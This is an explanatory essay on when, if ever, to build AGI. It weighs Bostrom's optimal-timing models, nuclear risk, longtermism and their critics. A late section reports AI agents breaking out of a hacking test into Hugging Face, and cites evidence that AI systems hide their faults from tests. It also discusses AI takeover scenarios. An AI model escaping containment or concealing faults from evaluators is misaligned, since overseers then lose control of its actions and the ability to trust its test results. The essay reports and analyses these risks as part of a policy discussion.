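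The gamble is easier to justify over a longer period. Even if the nuclear risk were only 0.1 percent a year, a gamble that carried a 10 percent risk but removed all later risk would lower the total risk over any period longer than about 105 years. But a person who accepts this could still prefer to wait twenty years and build AGI when it might be safer.

### Waiting and trying other things

If the nuclear risk is 1 percent a year, waiting one year to build AGI improves the odds if the delay cuts AGI's one-off risk from 10 percent to below about 9.2 percent. At the experts' estimate of 0.24 percent a year, the delay needs to cut AGI's risk only to just under 9.9 percent.

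Waiting can also give people time to find out how dangerous AGI is. Suppose the nuclear risk is 0.3 percent a year, and AGI's one-off risk is equally likely to be 2 percent or 18 percent. Building it now and never building it both give about an 86 percent chance of surviving 50 years. If people first spend five years finding out which figure is right, and then build AGI only if the risk is 2 percent, their chance rises to 89 percent. If the nuclear risk is 1 percent a year, however, waiting five years to find out gives them an 82 percent chance, compared with 86 percent if they build now. They should build AGI whichever figure is right, so the delay only exposes them to that nuclear risk for longer.

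The study is useful at the lower risk because people who wait this year can still build next year, but they may not be able to undo the release of a superintelligence. Nuclear war is also irreversible, so this is a strong argument for waiting only if the yearly danger is fairly low.

Unlike a football team throwing a Hail Mary, governments can try several things at once. The experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues thought that six policies together would halve the risk of nuclear catastrophe. Two of these were a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states, and reviews to find ways that a weapon could be detonated by accident or without authorization. Halving a yearly risk of 0.24 percent would raise the chance of avoiding a nuclear catastrophe for 50 years from 89 to 94 percent, which is better than the AGI gamble can do. But the experts gave each of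 those two policies only a 15 percent chance of adoption. With $500 million of funding, the chance rose to 25 percent for the network and 30 percent for the reviews. These low odds give some support to Macías's low opinion of human institutions.

Macías wanted work on missile shields and artificial food to go ahead alongside AI. But spreading money over several projects does not reduce the one-off risk from building AGI. If the world succeeds in building it with only a tenth of its effort, it still takes the whole risk.

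### Who has to prove what

Macías thinks that anyone who wants to ban AGI should at least propose another way out of nuclear danger. In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) puts the burden of proof on the builders, who he thinks must show that the risks are manageable. He appeals to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying precautions against serious or irreversible harm. He does not conclude that governments should prohibit AGI.

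Klotz supports this with evidence from evolution. Horseshoe crabs and their relatives have lasted more than 450 million years without general intelligence, while *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years and has already invented several ways to destroy itself. He acknowledges that an intelligent species might prevent catastrophes that horseshoe crabs could not, such as an asteroid strike, and calls this the most compelling objection. He replies that no such species has yet shown it can prevent its own extinction, and that intelligent species seem to create dangers faster than they learn to control them.

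This is weak evidence about AGI. It compares a whole lineage of crabs with a single species of ape, and one intelligent species is too small a sample to support a general law. The argument also partly supports Macías's case, because if intelligence has already put people in serious danger, their prospects without AGI are worse.

The precautionary principle does not settle the dispute, because waiting also carries serious and irreversible risks, such as nuclear war. A better reason to expect more evidence from the builders is that they want to impose a risk on billions of people who have not agreed to it, and they have the best access to the systems that outsiders would need to test. Critics who say that waiting is safer should still estimate how much harm waiting would do.

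### Tiny chances of vast gains

Some arguments for long shots rest only on the size of the prize. A one-in-a-billion chance of saving everyone alive is worth eight lives on average. If the prize also includes ten quadrillion people who might live in the future, the same chance is worth ten million lives, which by this reasoning is more than any malaria programme can offer.

In philosophy, "fanaticism" is the view that a tiny chance of a large enough gain is always better than a certain, substantial good. The best-known puzzle about it is Pascal's mugging, which Yudkowsky named in 2007 and Bostrom retold as a dialogue in 2009. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. You don't believe him, but he can keep raising the reward until even the tiny chance you give him of keeping his promise seems to make the deal worthwhile.

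Almost everyone would keep the wallet, but it is hard to justify that without accepting something else that seems wrong. Anyone who rejects fanaticism must hold that, at some point, no increase in a prize's size can make up for a slight fall in its probability. That would mean turning down a prize a trillion times larger because it was very slightly less likely.

Advocates of AGI can avoid the puzzle by replying that the chances involved are not tiny. Someone who gives the six premises of the Hail Mary case a 26 percent chance of all being true is weighing an ordinary risk, and so is someone who worries about a 10 percent chance of disaster.

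This reply works better for humanity as a whole than for a single donor. Suppose $1 billion of safety research would raise the chance of a good outcome by one percentage point, and every dollar helps equally. A gift of $10,000 would then raise that chance by one in ten million. That is tiny, but it differs from the mugger's probability because 100,000 such gifts would add up to the full percentage point. Without evidence that the research would have roughly that effect, though, donating is not much wiser than giving the mugger the wallet.

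## Models of how soon to build it

Nuclear war may never happen, but ageing and disease kill almost everyone who doesn't die of something else first. If AGI could cure ageing, everyone alive today would need it before they died, and a deadline like that can make a desperate bet sensible. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calculates how much risk people should accept for such a cure and how long they should wait for AGI to become safer.

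He takes a person-affecting view, on which only effects on people who exist now, or who will exist whatever we choose, make an outcome better or worse. An impersonal view also counts the welfare of people who might come to exist. Bostrom took the impersonal view in his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" and argued that even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely.

### Surgery for a fatal condition

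Bostrom compares building superintelligence to surgery for severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as some critics do. A patient who refuses the operation has a small chance of dying on any given day, but will probably die within months. They might die during the operation, or it might give them many more years in better health. They could also wait for a more skilful surgeon, at the risk of dying first.

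Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average living person has about 40 years left. He assumes superintelligence would cure ageing, so everyone would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, and live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, life expectancy becomes (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 years whenever x is below 97 percent.

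The general condition also allows for a change in the quality of life:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

- x is the probability that the launch kills everyone.
- m₀ is a person's yearly chance of dying before AGI, here 1/40.
- m₁ is the yearly chance of dying after a successful launch, here 1/1,400.
- q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after AGI.

If life after AGI were twice as good, the limit would rise to 98.6 percent. If AGI added only 20 years to the average life and made it no better, the limit would be 33 percent. The 97 percent figure therefore depends on a cure for ageing, and whether AGI could deliver one quickly is a separate question. This model also leaves out the option of waiting, which most people would choose at such odds.

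### How long to wait

In the next model, safety research lowers the risk by a steady fraction each year. Let P be the risk of a launch at some moment, and g the rate at which it is falling. Waiting one more year then has three effects:

- It lowers the chance of disaster by about g × P.
- It exposes each person to a chance m₀ of dying first. This costs them the long life only if the launch would have worked, so the loss is m₀ × (1 − P).
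- It gives them one year of life that does not depend on the launch. As a share of 1,400 years, this is worth m₁.

People should launch when the gains no longer exceed the loss, which happens when gP + m₁ = m₀(1 − P). Rearranging gives the best launch point:

P = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + g)

With g at 10 percent a year, this is 0.0243 / 0.125, or about 19 percent. If the risk starts at 50 percent, it takes about 9.5 years to fall that far. The appendix to Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* uses the same formula but treats 10 percent as the drop over a full year, which makes the continuous rate slightly higher (10.5 percent). Launch then comes after 9.4 years, when the risk is 18.6 percent, which matches the paper's tables.

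Anyone who follows this model accepts a nearly one-in-five chance of killing everyone. With eight billion people alive, that is 1.5 billion deaths on average. The reason not to wait longer is that the model has so many people dying in the meantime:

| Years of waiting | Chance that the launch kills everyone | Chance that a person alive today dies before the launch | Chance that they reach the long life |
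|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 5 | 30% | 12% | 62% |
| 9.4 | 19% | 21% | 64% |
| 20 | 6% | 39% | 57% |
| 30 | 2% | 53% | 46% |

The formula for the launch point does not include the starting risk, so a higher starting risk makes the wait longer, but people still launch at 19 percent. The speed of safety research matters much more. If the risk starts at 50 percent and halves every year, people should wait 3.9 years and launch at about 3 percent. If it falls by only 1 percent a year, waiting achieves so little that they should launch at once at any risk up to 69 percent. The longest waits come from a very high starting risk and slow progress. For a 95 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year, the formula gives 31 years, although the published table has 14.3, which looks like a misprint.

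The model also overstates how many people would die during a short wait. It assumes that 2.5 percent of people die every year, or about 200 million. By Bostrom's own count, 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, about 0.75 percent of the population. The rates differ because most people with 40 years left to live will not die in the next ten. With the real death rate, the same formula gives a launch after 20 years, at about 6 percent risk. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, so the best launch point on Bostrom's other assumptions is between 6 and 19 percent risk.

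Ordinary medicine also affects the answer. If doctors and aid workers raised remaining life expectancy from 40 to 50 years, people following the formula would wait 11 years and launch at 15 percent. Direct work on disease reduces the harm of waiting, which gives people time to make AGI safer.

### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

Many people care less about benefits that are further in the future. Bostrom accounts for this with a discount rate of 3 percent a year, so a year of life about 23 years from now counts half as much as a year today. Those 1,400 years are then worth about 33 years today, and the highest acceptable risk for launching now rather than never falls from 97 percent to 44 percent.

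Bostrom then supposes that life after AGI is twice as good, which has the opposite effect. Finally, he adds risk aversion. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or ended it immediately, which suggests they value the second 40 years less than the first. He uses a curve from health economics on which doubling the length of a life makes it about 1.67 times as valuable.

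The table starts from a 50 percent risk and adds these assumptions one at a time. Each cell gives the best length of time to wait and the risk at launch.

| Assumption added | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| None (years of life only) | 9.4 years, 19% | Launch now, 50% |
| 3% discount rate | 11.3 years, 15% | 29.1 years, 37% |
| Life after AGI is twice as good | 6.7 years, 25% | Launch now, 50% |
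| Risk aversion | 8.4 years, 21% | 4.4 years, 48% |

These choices matter little when safety research makes good progress, but they shift the best time to build AGI by decades when it is slow. Bostrom concludes that the best delays are usually modest, but applying that to the real world requires some idea of how fast safety research progresses.

### A pause once AGI exists

Bostrom next separates the years before AGI is available from any later pause before its full release. He expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the actual system and use it to help them. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5 percent a year until then. During the pause, it falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, then 25 percent a year for one year, then more slowly.

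If a launch today would carry a 50 percent risk, the best pause in this scenario is 1.3 years. The pause ends when the fast progress runs out, and the remaining risk is about 20 percent. If people could also choose when AGI arrived, they would do best to have it immediately and still pause for 1.3 years, a strategy Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". They would launch five years earlier, at a risk of about 26 percent.

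His case for hurrying in these scenarios relies heavily on the burst of safety progress, for which he gives reasons but no data. He also accepts that the arrival date is hard to change, because it depends on technical difficulty and fierce competition.

People will not know how dangerous the system is, so Bostrom adds safety tests to the model. In this version, the starting risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent, and a system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. In the five-year scenario, tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lower the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 percent. In a scenario where AGI is available at once, they shorten the pause by two years and slightly raise the risk, because people launch sooner after good results. The tests can identify a very dangerous system, but they cannot reliably distinguish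 a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one.

A breakthrough against ageing that did not need AGI would also justify a longer pause. If it cut the death rate to 1/1,400 by the time AGI arrived, the best pause in the five-year scenario would rise from 1.3 to 6.3 years. Some readers have complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, which is fair because his main results assume that AGI is the only way to live much longer.

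### Who would want to hurry

The best launch date differs from person to person. By the basic formula, someone who expects to live ten more years should want a launch within about four months, when the risk is still 48 percent. Someone who expects to live sixty more should prefer to wait almost 13 years, until the risk falls to 13 percent. People who are poor or in pain also have less to lose and more to gain.

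Many philosophers think that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. Bostrom argues that this favours launching earlier, because the old, the sick and the poor would gain most from it. He notes that people in poor countries have fewer years left to live, on average, than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

Bostrom considers the objection that people who reach seventy have had a full life and gain little from more years. If so, the young have more to lose from a bad launch, and the launch should come later. He rejects this partly because of a study of hospital patients over 80, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month out of a year of life for excellent health.

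The argument from the worst off depends on them sharing in the benefits of AGI. In Bostrom's models, everyone gets the longer life, including people who cannot get a malaria net today. Concern for the worst off is also a reason to buy malaria nets, which, unlike building AGI, does not risk killing everyone.

### Objections and replies

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström makes three main objections to Bostrom's paper and calls the case for speeding up AI abhorrent in present circumstances.

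A surgeon needs the patient's consent, but nobody has asked the people whom AGI would affect. Häggström thinks AI developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. He doesn't require everyone to agree, because that would amount to a ban. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent, but he told readers online that the patient would presumably make the final decision, and that calculating the odds can help whoever decides. A single patient can make that decision alone, but building AGI would be one operation on eight billion people, and if it failed, those who voted against it would die with the rest.

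*People want more than long and pleasant lives.* Häggström doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse to live to 1,000. He cites no survey, but his point does not depend on the exact number. People care about their children, their communities and whether humanity survives. Bostrom does consider love for relatives, but only for those already alive. He argues that it roughly cancels out, because old people want more time for their grandchildren and young people want their grandparents to live.

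Bostrom writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". Häggström replies that Bostrom is still responsible for choosing to publish the person-affecting analysis and leave the impersonal one for later. He fears that AI executives will treat the paper as permission despite the disclaimer. Bostrom admitted online that people may well misuse it in this way. He also said that he does not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, and studies it as one part of a more complicated ethics.

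Another objection from the online discussion is that the same reasoning would have justified earlier generations in gambling everything. Suppose someone in 1800 had offered humanity a potion with a 10 percent chance of giving everyone 1,400 years and a 90 percent chance of killing them all. Bostrom's first model implies that they should have drunk it, in which case probably nobody would be alive today. A defender can reply that no such potion existed, whereas superintelligence may be possible. But the example tests a principle, so the potion doesn't need to be real. A stricter defender could say that people who never come to exist lose nothing, which is coherent but hard to believe.

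Even a little concern for future people can justify a much longer wait. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, and people now alive would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make future generations more likely. They could then wait almost 20 years, by which time the risk would be 6 percent, a third of its level at the selfish optimum.

The gap is even larger if the only aim is for humanity to survive. The only harm from waiting is then the yearly risk of extinction from other causes, since ordinary deaths don't count. If that risk is 0.1 percent a year, and safety improves by 10 percent a year, people should launch when the risk from AI is about 1 percent. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) likewise found that it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent. It also found that selfish people should accept more,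 and they may be the ones who decide when to launch.

Bostrom says in his footnotes that x can also stand for the expected share of the population that a launch would kill. The model therefore treats a 19 percent chance of killing everyone as no worse than certain death for 19 percent of people. The second outcome would leave 6.5 billion survivors who could have children, yet hardly anyone would agree to kill 1.5 billion people so that the others could live for centuries. Bostrom answered online that killing people by lottery may be wrong in ways that allowing technology to continue is not. If so, the numbers in his tables are not enough to determine when a launch is permissible.

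### What if AGI only makes people richer?

The economist Charles Jones studied a related choice in his 2024 paper "The A.I. Dilemma". As Bostrom summarises it, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best choice depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer.

As a simplified example, suppose that a person values a year of life at six times what they spend in it, and that AGI would multiply their income by fifty. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to their satisfaction (logarithmic utility, or a risk-aversion figure of 1), they should accept up to a 39 percent risk of death from AGI. If satisfaction levels off faster, with a risk-aversion figure of 2, even unlimited income would justify a risk of at most 14 percent.

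Jones found that people should tolerate far more risk if AI also lowers death rates, because a rich person who gains little from buying more can still enjoy another year of life. The willingness to accept very large risks therefore comes mostly from the hope of longer lives. A very poor person would gain more from the same rise in income and might accept a higher risk, but giving them money would also help, without endangering anyone else.

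### Promising safety without too much delay

All these results depend on how quickly safety research reduces the risk, and nobody has measured that. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks what a regulator can promise without knowing that rate. The model covers the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms the top human experts at nearly all intellectual tasks. The regulator wants to limit the monthly chance that people permanently lose control of AI, while keeping the delay short enough that a rival cannot take the lead.

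Gan takes the main numbers from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. At full speed this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and the leading developers can delay for about 12 months. Gan's limit on danger is about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies.

Without safety research, the final AI would be about 57 times as dangerous as that limit allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. If a company put all its computing power into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months, which fits within the 30 available. But if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no plan can keep both promises.

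Gan's own plan is to spend a year on safety alone and then develop AI at the original pace. Because computing power doubles every six months in the model, a company that waits a year has four times as much. It can then do the AI research it originally planned with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use the rest for safety. The plan works if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as Gan assumes. At that level, it leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. Customers get no AI services until the 30 months are over, so they lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service.

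In Gan's main scenario, pausing for a year at the start and moving research computers to safety work cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent, and no later start does better. A later pause is clearly better only if safety research becomes more productive as AI improves and early findings also go out of date. If productivity triples and half the early knowledge is lost, the best pause starts in the tenth month and lowers the risk to 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for a pause at the start.

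This is some evidence against Bostrom's advice to hurry first and pause late, but it doesn't directly contradict it. Gan's story begins when AI can already do all of its developers' programming, which Bostrom might consider close to the point where he would pause.

Gan's model also assumes much faster safety research than Bostrom's typical cases do. Each month of research cuts all later danger by 8.3 percent, which compounds to about 64 percent in a year. At that rate, starting from a 50 percent risk, the best choice under Bostrom's basic formula is to wait three years and launch at about 2 percent risk. If research cut the danger by only 1 percent a year, the best choice under the same formula would be to launch immediately. Gan's rate comes from fitting the model to the AI Futures Project's guesses, so it is not a measurement either. Other forecasters put the danger far below 75 percent,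 and median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 percent.

### From a best date to a policy

Bostrom writes as if someone could choose the right date, though he admits that nobody can. Competition may push the date earlier than anyone would choose. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which the developers who worry most about their rivals' carelessness have the strongest reason to race, which raises the danger for everyone.

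A badly run pause could also make things worse. Bostrom's examples include work moving to less careful countries or into secret military programmes, and a temporary ban becoming permanent. Chips and methods could keep improving during a pause, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends. He is most comfortable with a pause in which the leading company uses its lead to take extra precautions, because that pause ends when a rival catches up. But he thinks current leads are only a few months long, which is too short for the 1.3-year pause in his own scenario.

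The calls to slow down in 2026 were mostly for shorter or more flexible measures than a general ban. The AI company employees who signed the July letter wanted governments to develop tools for pacing AI. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project has listed four options:

- a temporary pause in improving the most advanced AI, with all computers serving customers;
- minimum shares of computing power for customers and published safety research, such as 70 and 25 percent;
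- a rule that companies may use only models at least nine months old for AI research;
- a limit on each company's existential risk, such as 1 percent a month, with outside assessors as judges.

In Gan's model, a pause spent only serving customers is a poor use of time because safety knowledge grows at half its usual speed. The risk limit is the most direct of the four, but it requires assessors to measure a risk on which experts' estimates differ by a factor of ten.

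Amodei has argued that slower progress could give safety work another year or two, but the wait he proposes is only 60 to 90 days. If safety improved as fast as Bostrom expects in the first months after AGI, that wait would remove 18 to 26 percent of the remaining risk. In Bostrom's basic model, a 90-day wait at that rate is worthwhile whenever the risk is above about 2 percent. Even people who care only about those now alive should therefore support it, unless they think that AI is already very safe or that the law would fail in practice. Sacks's complaint about regulatory capture is an objection to how the law would work in practice.

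### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. The incident is strong evidence that a leading company can fail to contain its own AI. Bostrom expects fast safety progress after AGI arrives, partly because researchers will be able to run the system in controlled conditions. That research is more dangerous if the system can get out. Häggström also cites growing evidence that AI systems are becoming aware enough of their situation to hide their faults, which would make good test results weaker evidence of safety.

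The break-in does not show how likely AI is to kill everyone. An agent that is only trying to do well on a test can do serious damage without wanting to harm anyone, and whether a much stronger system would go further is a matter of judgement. Even so, a person who had given equal odds to a 5 percent risk and a 50 percent risk might reasonably move towards the higher figure. If such a break-in is three times as likely when the risk is 50 percent, their average estimate should rise from about 28 to 39 percent.

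In Bostrom's formula, a higher estimate of today's risk is a reason to wait longer. But the break-in might also suggest that AI is harder to make safe than people thought, and in the formula that is a reason to accept more risk. If it lowered the expected rate of safety progress from 10 to 5 percent a year, the risk at which people should launch would rise from 19 to 32 percent, because waiting would achieve less. Most people would see slow progress on safety as a reason for more caution. The formula has the opposite result because it counts the deaths of people now alive and gives no weight to anyone who might live after them.

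## Whose interests count: people alive now and future generations

The short waits in Bostrom's 2026 paper depend on its person-affecting view. On the impersonal view of his 2003 paper, the advice about speed is nearly the opposite.

### What a second of delay costs

Bostrom (2003) argues in *Astronomical Waste* that a civilisation spread across many star systems could support people with the energy that stars now radiate into empty space. Every year before such a civilisation exists, the lives it could have supported are lost. He estimates this loss for the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way and contains about 10 trillion (10¹³) stars.

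- If each star supported 10 billion people of flesh and blood, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people. One second of delay would then lose more than 10 trillion lives.
- If people lived as computer simulations, each star could power 10⁴² operations a second. A human brain needs about 10¹⁷ at most, so the loss would be about 10³⁸ lives a century, or 10²⁹ a second.

Bostrom argues that these figures make reducing the risk of extinction more important than speed, though they seem to call for haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, while anything people do now is likely to change the date of settlement by decades at most. If the settled future would last a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would lose 1 percent of it. Extinction would lose all of it, so lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years. Bostrom's own figure is "over 10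 million years". He concludes that standard utilitarians, who want the greatest total welfare, should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four".

By the same ratio, a one-year pause in building AGI is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by a ten-millionth of a percentage point. In Bostrom's 2026 model, if safety improves by 10 percent a year, the last year of waiting has to lower the risk by about 2 percentage points to be worthwhile.

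Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Its supporters usually prefer safety to speed because of this arithmetic. They can still favour speed if they think delay makes extinction more likely, for instance through nuclear war. Otherwise the case for speed has to depend on the interests of people alive now, some of whom will die while they wait. The phrase "astronomical waste" has also changed its meaning. According to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, writers now typically use it to mean the loss from never settling space, or from settling it badly, rather than from settling it late.

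The 2003 paper also considers the person-affecting view. If no one alive today lives to see space settled, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each person, a disaster on roughly the same scale as poverty, hunger and disease. But Bostrom thought it overconfident to put the chance that a breakthrough such as a cure for ageing would come in time for them below about 1 percent. If some people alive now might live for millions of years, they have a strong interest in both speed and safety, a trade-off he modelled in 2026.

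### The case for strong longtermism

In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that the most important feature of what people do today is its impact on the far future, meaning everything from about a hundred years ahead. Their precise version covers the most important decisions, such as where to give money or which career to choose. They argue that in these decisions, any option close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future and does most of its good then.

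They treat bed nets as roughly the best near-term use of money. Nets save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. Their main estimate of the number of future lives is 10²⁴, which allows for some chance of space settlement or conscious digital minds. Their most cautious estimate, 10¹⁴, assumes people stay on Earth for a million years, with 10 billion lives a century.

For AI, they note that experts tend to put the chance of an existential catastrophe from superintelligence at 1 to 10 percent, but they use 0.1 percent to be cautious. They guess that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would prevent 1 percent of those catastrophes, which lowers the total risk by one in 100,000. A gift of $100 is a ten-millionth of that sum, so it lowers the risk by one in a trillion. If 10²⁴ people will live in the future, that reduction is worth a trillion lives in expectation.

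| Lives saved per $100, on average | 10²⁴ future people | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Preventing pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Bed nets (near-term effects only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

Only AI safety beats bed nets in every column, but its numbers are the least certain. Astronomers can count asteroids, but nobody has measured how much risk $1 billion of safety research removes. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge the lack of hard evidence and list such estimates among the weakest points in their case. The estimates also depend on safety work being neglected. When they wrote, the one major foundation with a focus on AI risk was spending under $30 million a year on it, so a donor today would need newer figures.

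This argument supports Tomas, the trustee who wanted to move money from malaria to AI safety. It doesn't support Mara's wish for AGI as soon as possible, and it doesn't reduce the good that bed nets do.

The argument fails if welfare counts for less just because it comes later. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, a life lived 1,000 years from now counts about 1/21,000 as much as a life today. Most moral philosophers reject this kind of discounting, because the date of someone's suffering seems to be no reason to care less about it.

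### People who may never exist

On a person-affecting view, extinction does not harm the people who would have been born later, so nearly all of the huge numbers above no longer count.

Greaves and MacAskill reply that people could survive an AI disaster. A dictator with a superintelligence, or the superintelligence itself, might rule a vast population for as long as civilisation lasts. That population will exist with or without safety work, but the work could make its members' lives better. A strict defender of the person-affecting view could say that our choices will change which people are born, so no particular person would be better off. But climate policy also changes who is born, and most of the people whom global warming will harm are not yet alive, yet few people think this cancels the duty to cut emissions.

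The reply is good, but it covers only some of the possible disasters. Anyone who accepts it should ask how likely a lasting tyranny is, which is a different question from how likely extinction is.

Counting only people alive today doesn't necessarily favour malaria nets over AI safety, either. On the cautious numbers above, $100 of safety work saves 0.008 lives among the eight billion people now living, about a third of what nets achieve. But if the risk is 5 percent, a common answer in surveys of researchers, it saves 0.4 lives, sixteen times as many as nets. This assumes that the catastrophe would come while today's people are still alive, and the estimate also relies on the same guess about what $1 billion can do. The choice between nets and safety work can therefore depend more on the size of the risk than on whether future generations count.

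### Steering the far future

Most of what people do today will make no foreseeable difference in a thousand years. Greaves and MacAskill accept this for many decisions, but they think a few outcomes last. Extinction is one, because humans would not evolve again. Permanent rule by an AI is another. If an action today changes the odds of such an outcome, its effects don't fade.

Greaves and MacAskill also consider a would-be longtermist in the Middle Ages, who might have promoted the spread of Christianity by violence and would never have thought of science. People today may be just as blind to what matters most. They answer that we can only act on what we know, leaving some room for possibilities we haven't thought of. If we know too little, we can pay for research or save the money for later. That is reasonable advice, but the medieval longtermist was also acting on what he knew. Safety research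 carries a similar danger. A method that makes AI reliably obey its owner would prevent an AI takeover, but it would also be very useful to the dictator in Greaves and MacAskill's example.

### How much future there is to save

The philosopher David Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that every future person counts fully, but he questions how many future people to expect. Many people who want to reduce existential risk also think the risk is very high. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has put it at one in six by 2100. Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that such a high risk weakens the case for reducing it, because a very dangerous world probably has a short future.

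His simplest model gives every century the same value and the same risk of extinction. If the risk is 20 percent a century, people can expect about four more centuries. Removing all of this century's risk raises that to five, so making this century safe adds at most one century of human life. Removing a trillionth of this century's risk would be worth a trillionth of a century, and lifting several people out of poverty might be worth more.

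The result is very different if the danger ends quickly. Suppose the risk is 20 percent a century for two centuries and 0.1 percent a century after that. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the same cut is worth only 0.4 centuries, because humanity will probably not survive the period anyway. Thorstad doubts that humanity will become wise enough, or spend enough on safety, to end the danger quickly. For lack of space, he sets aside the possibility that AI will end it. That possibility matters here because Yampolskiy and others expect a safe superintelligence to do so. Anyone who shares their hope has an answer to Thorstad, and also a strong reason to ensure that the superintelligence is safe.

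Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, tests a well-known estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of what it would cost to prevent a plague that ends humanity. In one of their models, spending $250 billion saves a year of life for every $18 to $50. But the estimate assumes that humanity, if it escapes the plague, survives for a million years. If humanity instead faces a total existential risk of 20 percent a century, and the spending reduces risk only in this century, each year of life saved costs between $35,000 and $100,000, compared with about $100 through good health charities.

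Thorstad also corrects an assumption longtermists often make, that the population will stay near the number that the Earth, or the galaxy, could support. In most rich countries, women have had fewer than two children on average for decades, and poorer countries are following. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if this continues, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. With 30 billion future people, Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures for AI safety give 0.03 lives saved per $100, almost the same as for bed nets.

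*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to be nearly sure either that humans will survive for a billion years or that they won't. If you give even a 1 percent chance to extinction risk falling to one in a million per century after this one, then by Thorstad's own formula, cutting this century's 20 percent risk by a tenth is worth about 200 centuries on average. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), also defends the simple argument that the future could hold an enormous number of people, perhaps 10⁵².

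Thorstad's conclusions follow from his models' assumptions, but it is hard to be 99 percent sure of any assumption about the next million years. The case for reducing existential risk survives, though most of the expected value comes from one unlikely and very good scenario. A 1 percent chance of that scenario is still far larger than the tiny chances that make Pascal's mugging absurd.

### A case for speed without the far future

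Matthew Barnett wants AI to advance faster and bases his case on the interests of people alive today. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, points out that experts disagree about what a housing policy will do over twenty or thirty years. He thinks nobody can know what a pause in AI would do over billions of years. Faster medical progress and greater wealth in the coming decades are easier to foresee.

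Barnett also argues that Bostrom's reasoning suits asteroids better than AI. An asteroid could leave the Earth lifeless, but an AI that killed everyone would still be here, and it might build its own civilisation and settle the galaxy. He calls this a catastrophe of replacement. It would be a disaster for eight billion people, but it would not leave the future empty, so he thinks we should weigh it against the good that AI could do for the same eight billion. He would accept a one-year delay to lower the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay to lower it by one.

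On a simple count of lives, both judgements are correct. With eight billion people alive, each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths. A ten-year delay would lead to about 550 million deaths if AI could have prevented every death, well short of the "nearly a billion" that Barnett gives. The delay would save as many lives as it lost if it lowered the risk of extinction by about 7 percentage points. A smaller reduction would be enough if AI prevented only some deaths, or if we counted years of life, since extinction would kill children as well as the old.

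The best answer came from David Denkenberger, who observed in the comments that Barnett's argument works only if a future run by AI is worth almost exactly as much as one run by people. If it is even slightly worse, the difference over billions of years far outweighs eight billion lives. Barnett replied that people will probably lose control at some point anyway, so preventing a takeover only delays it for a short time by cosmic standards. Denkenberger agrees that this loss is likely, but Barnett's reply requires it to be certain, because even a 1 percent chance of keeping control for good leaves the stakes astronomical.

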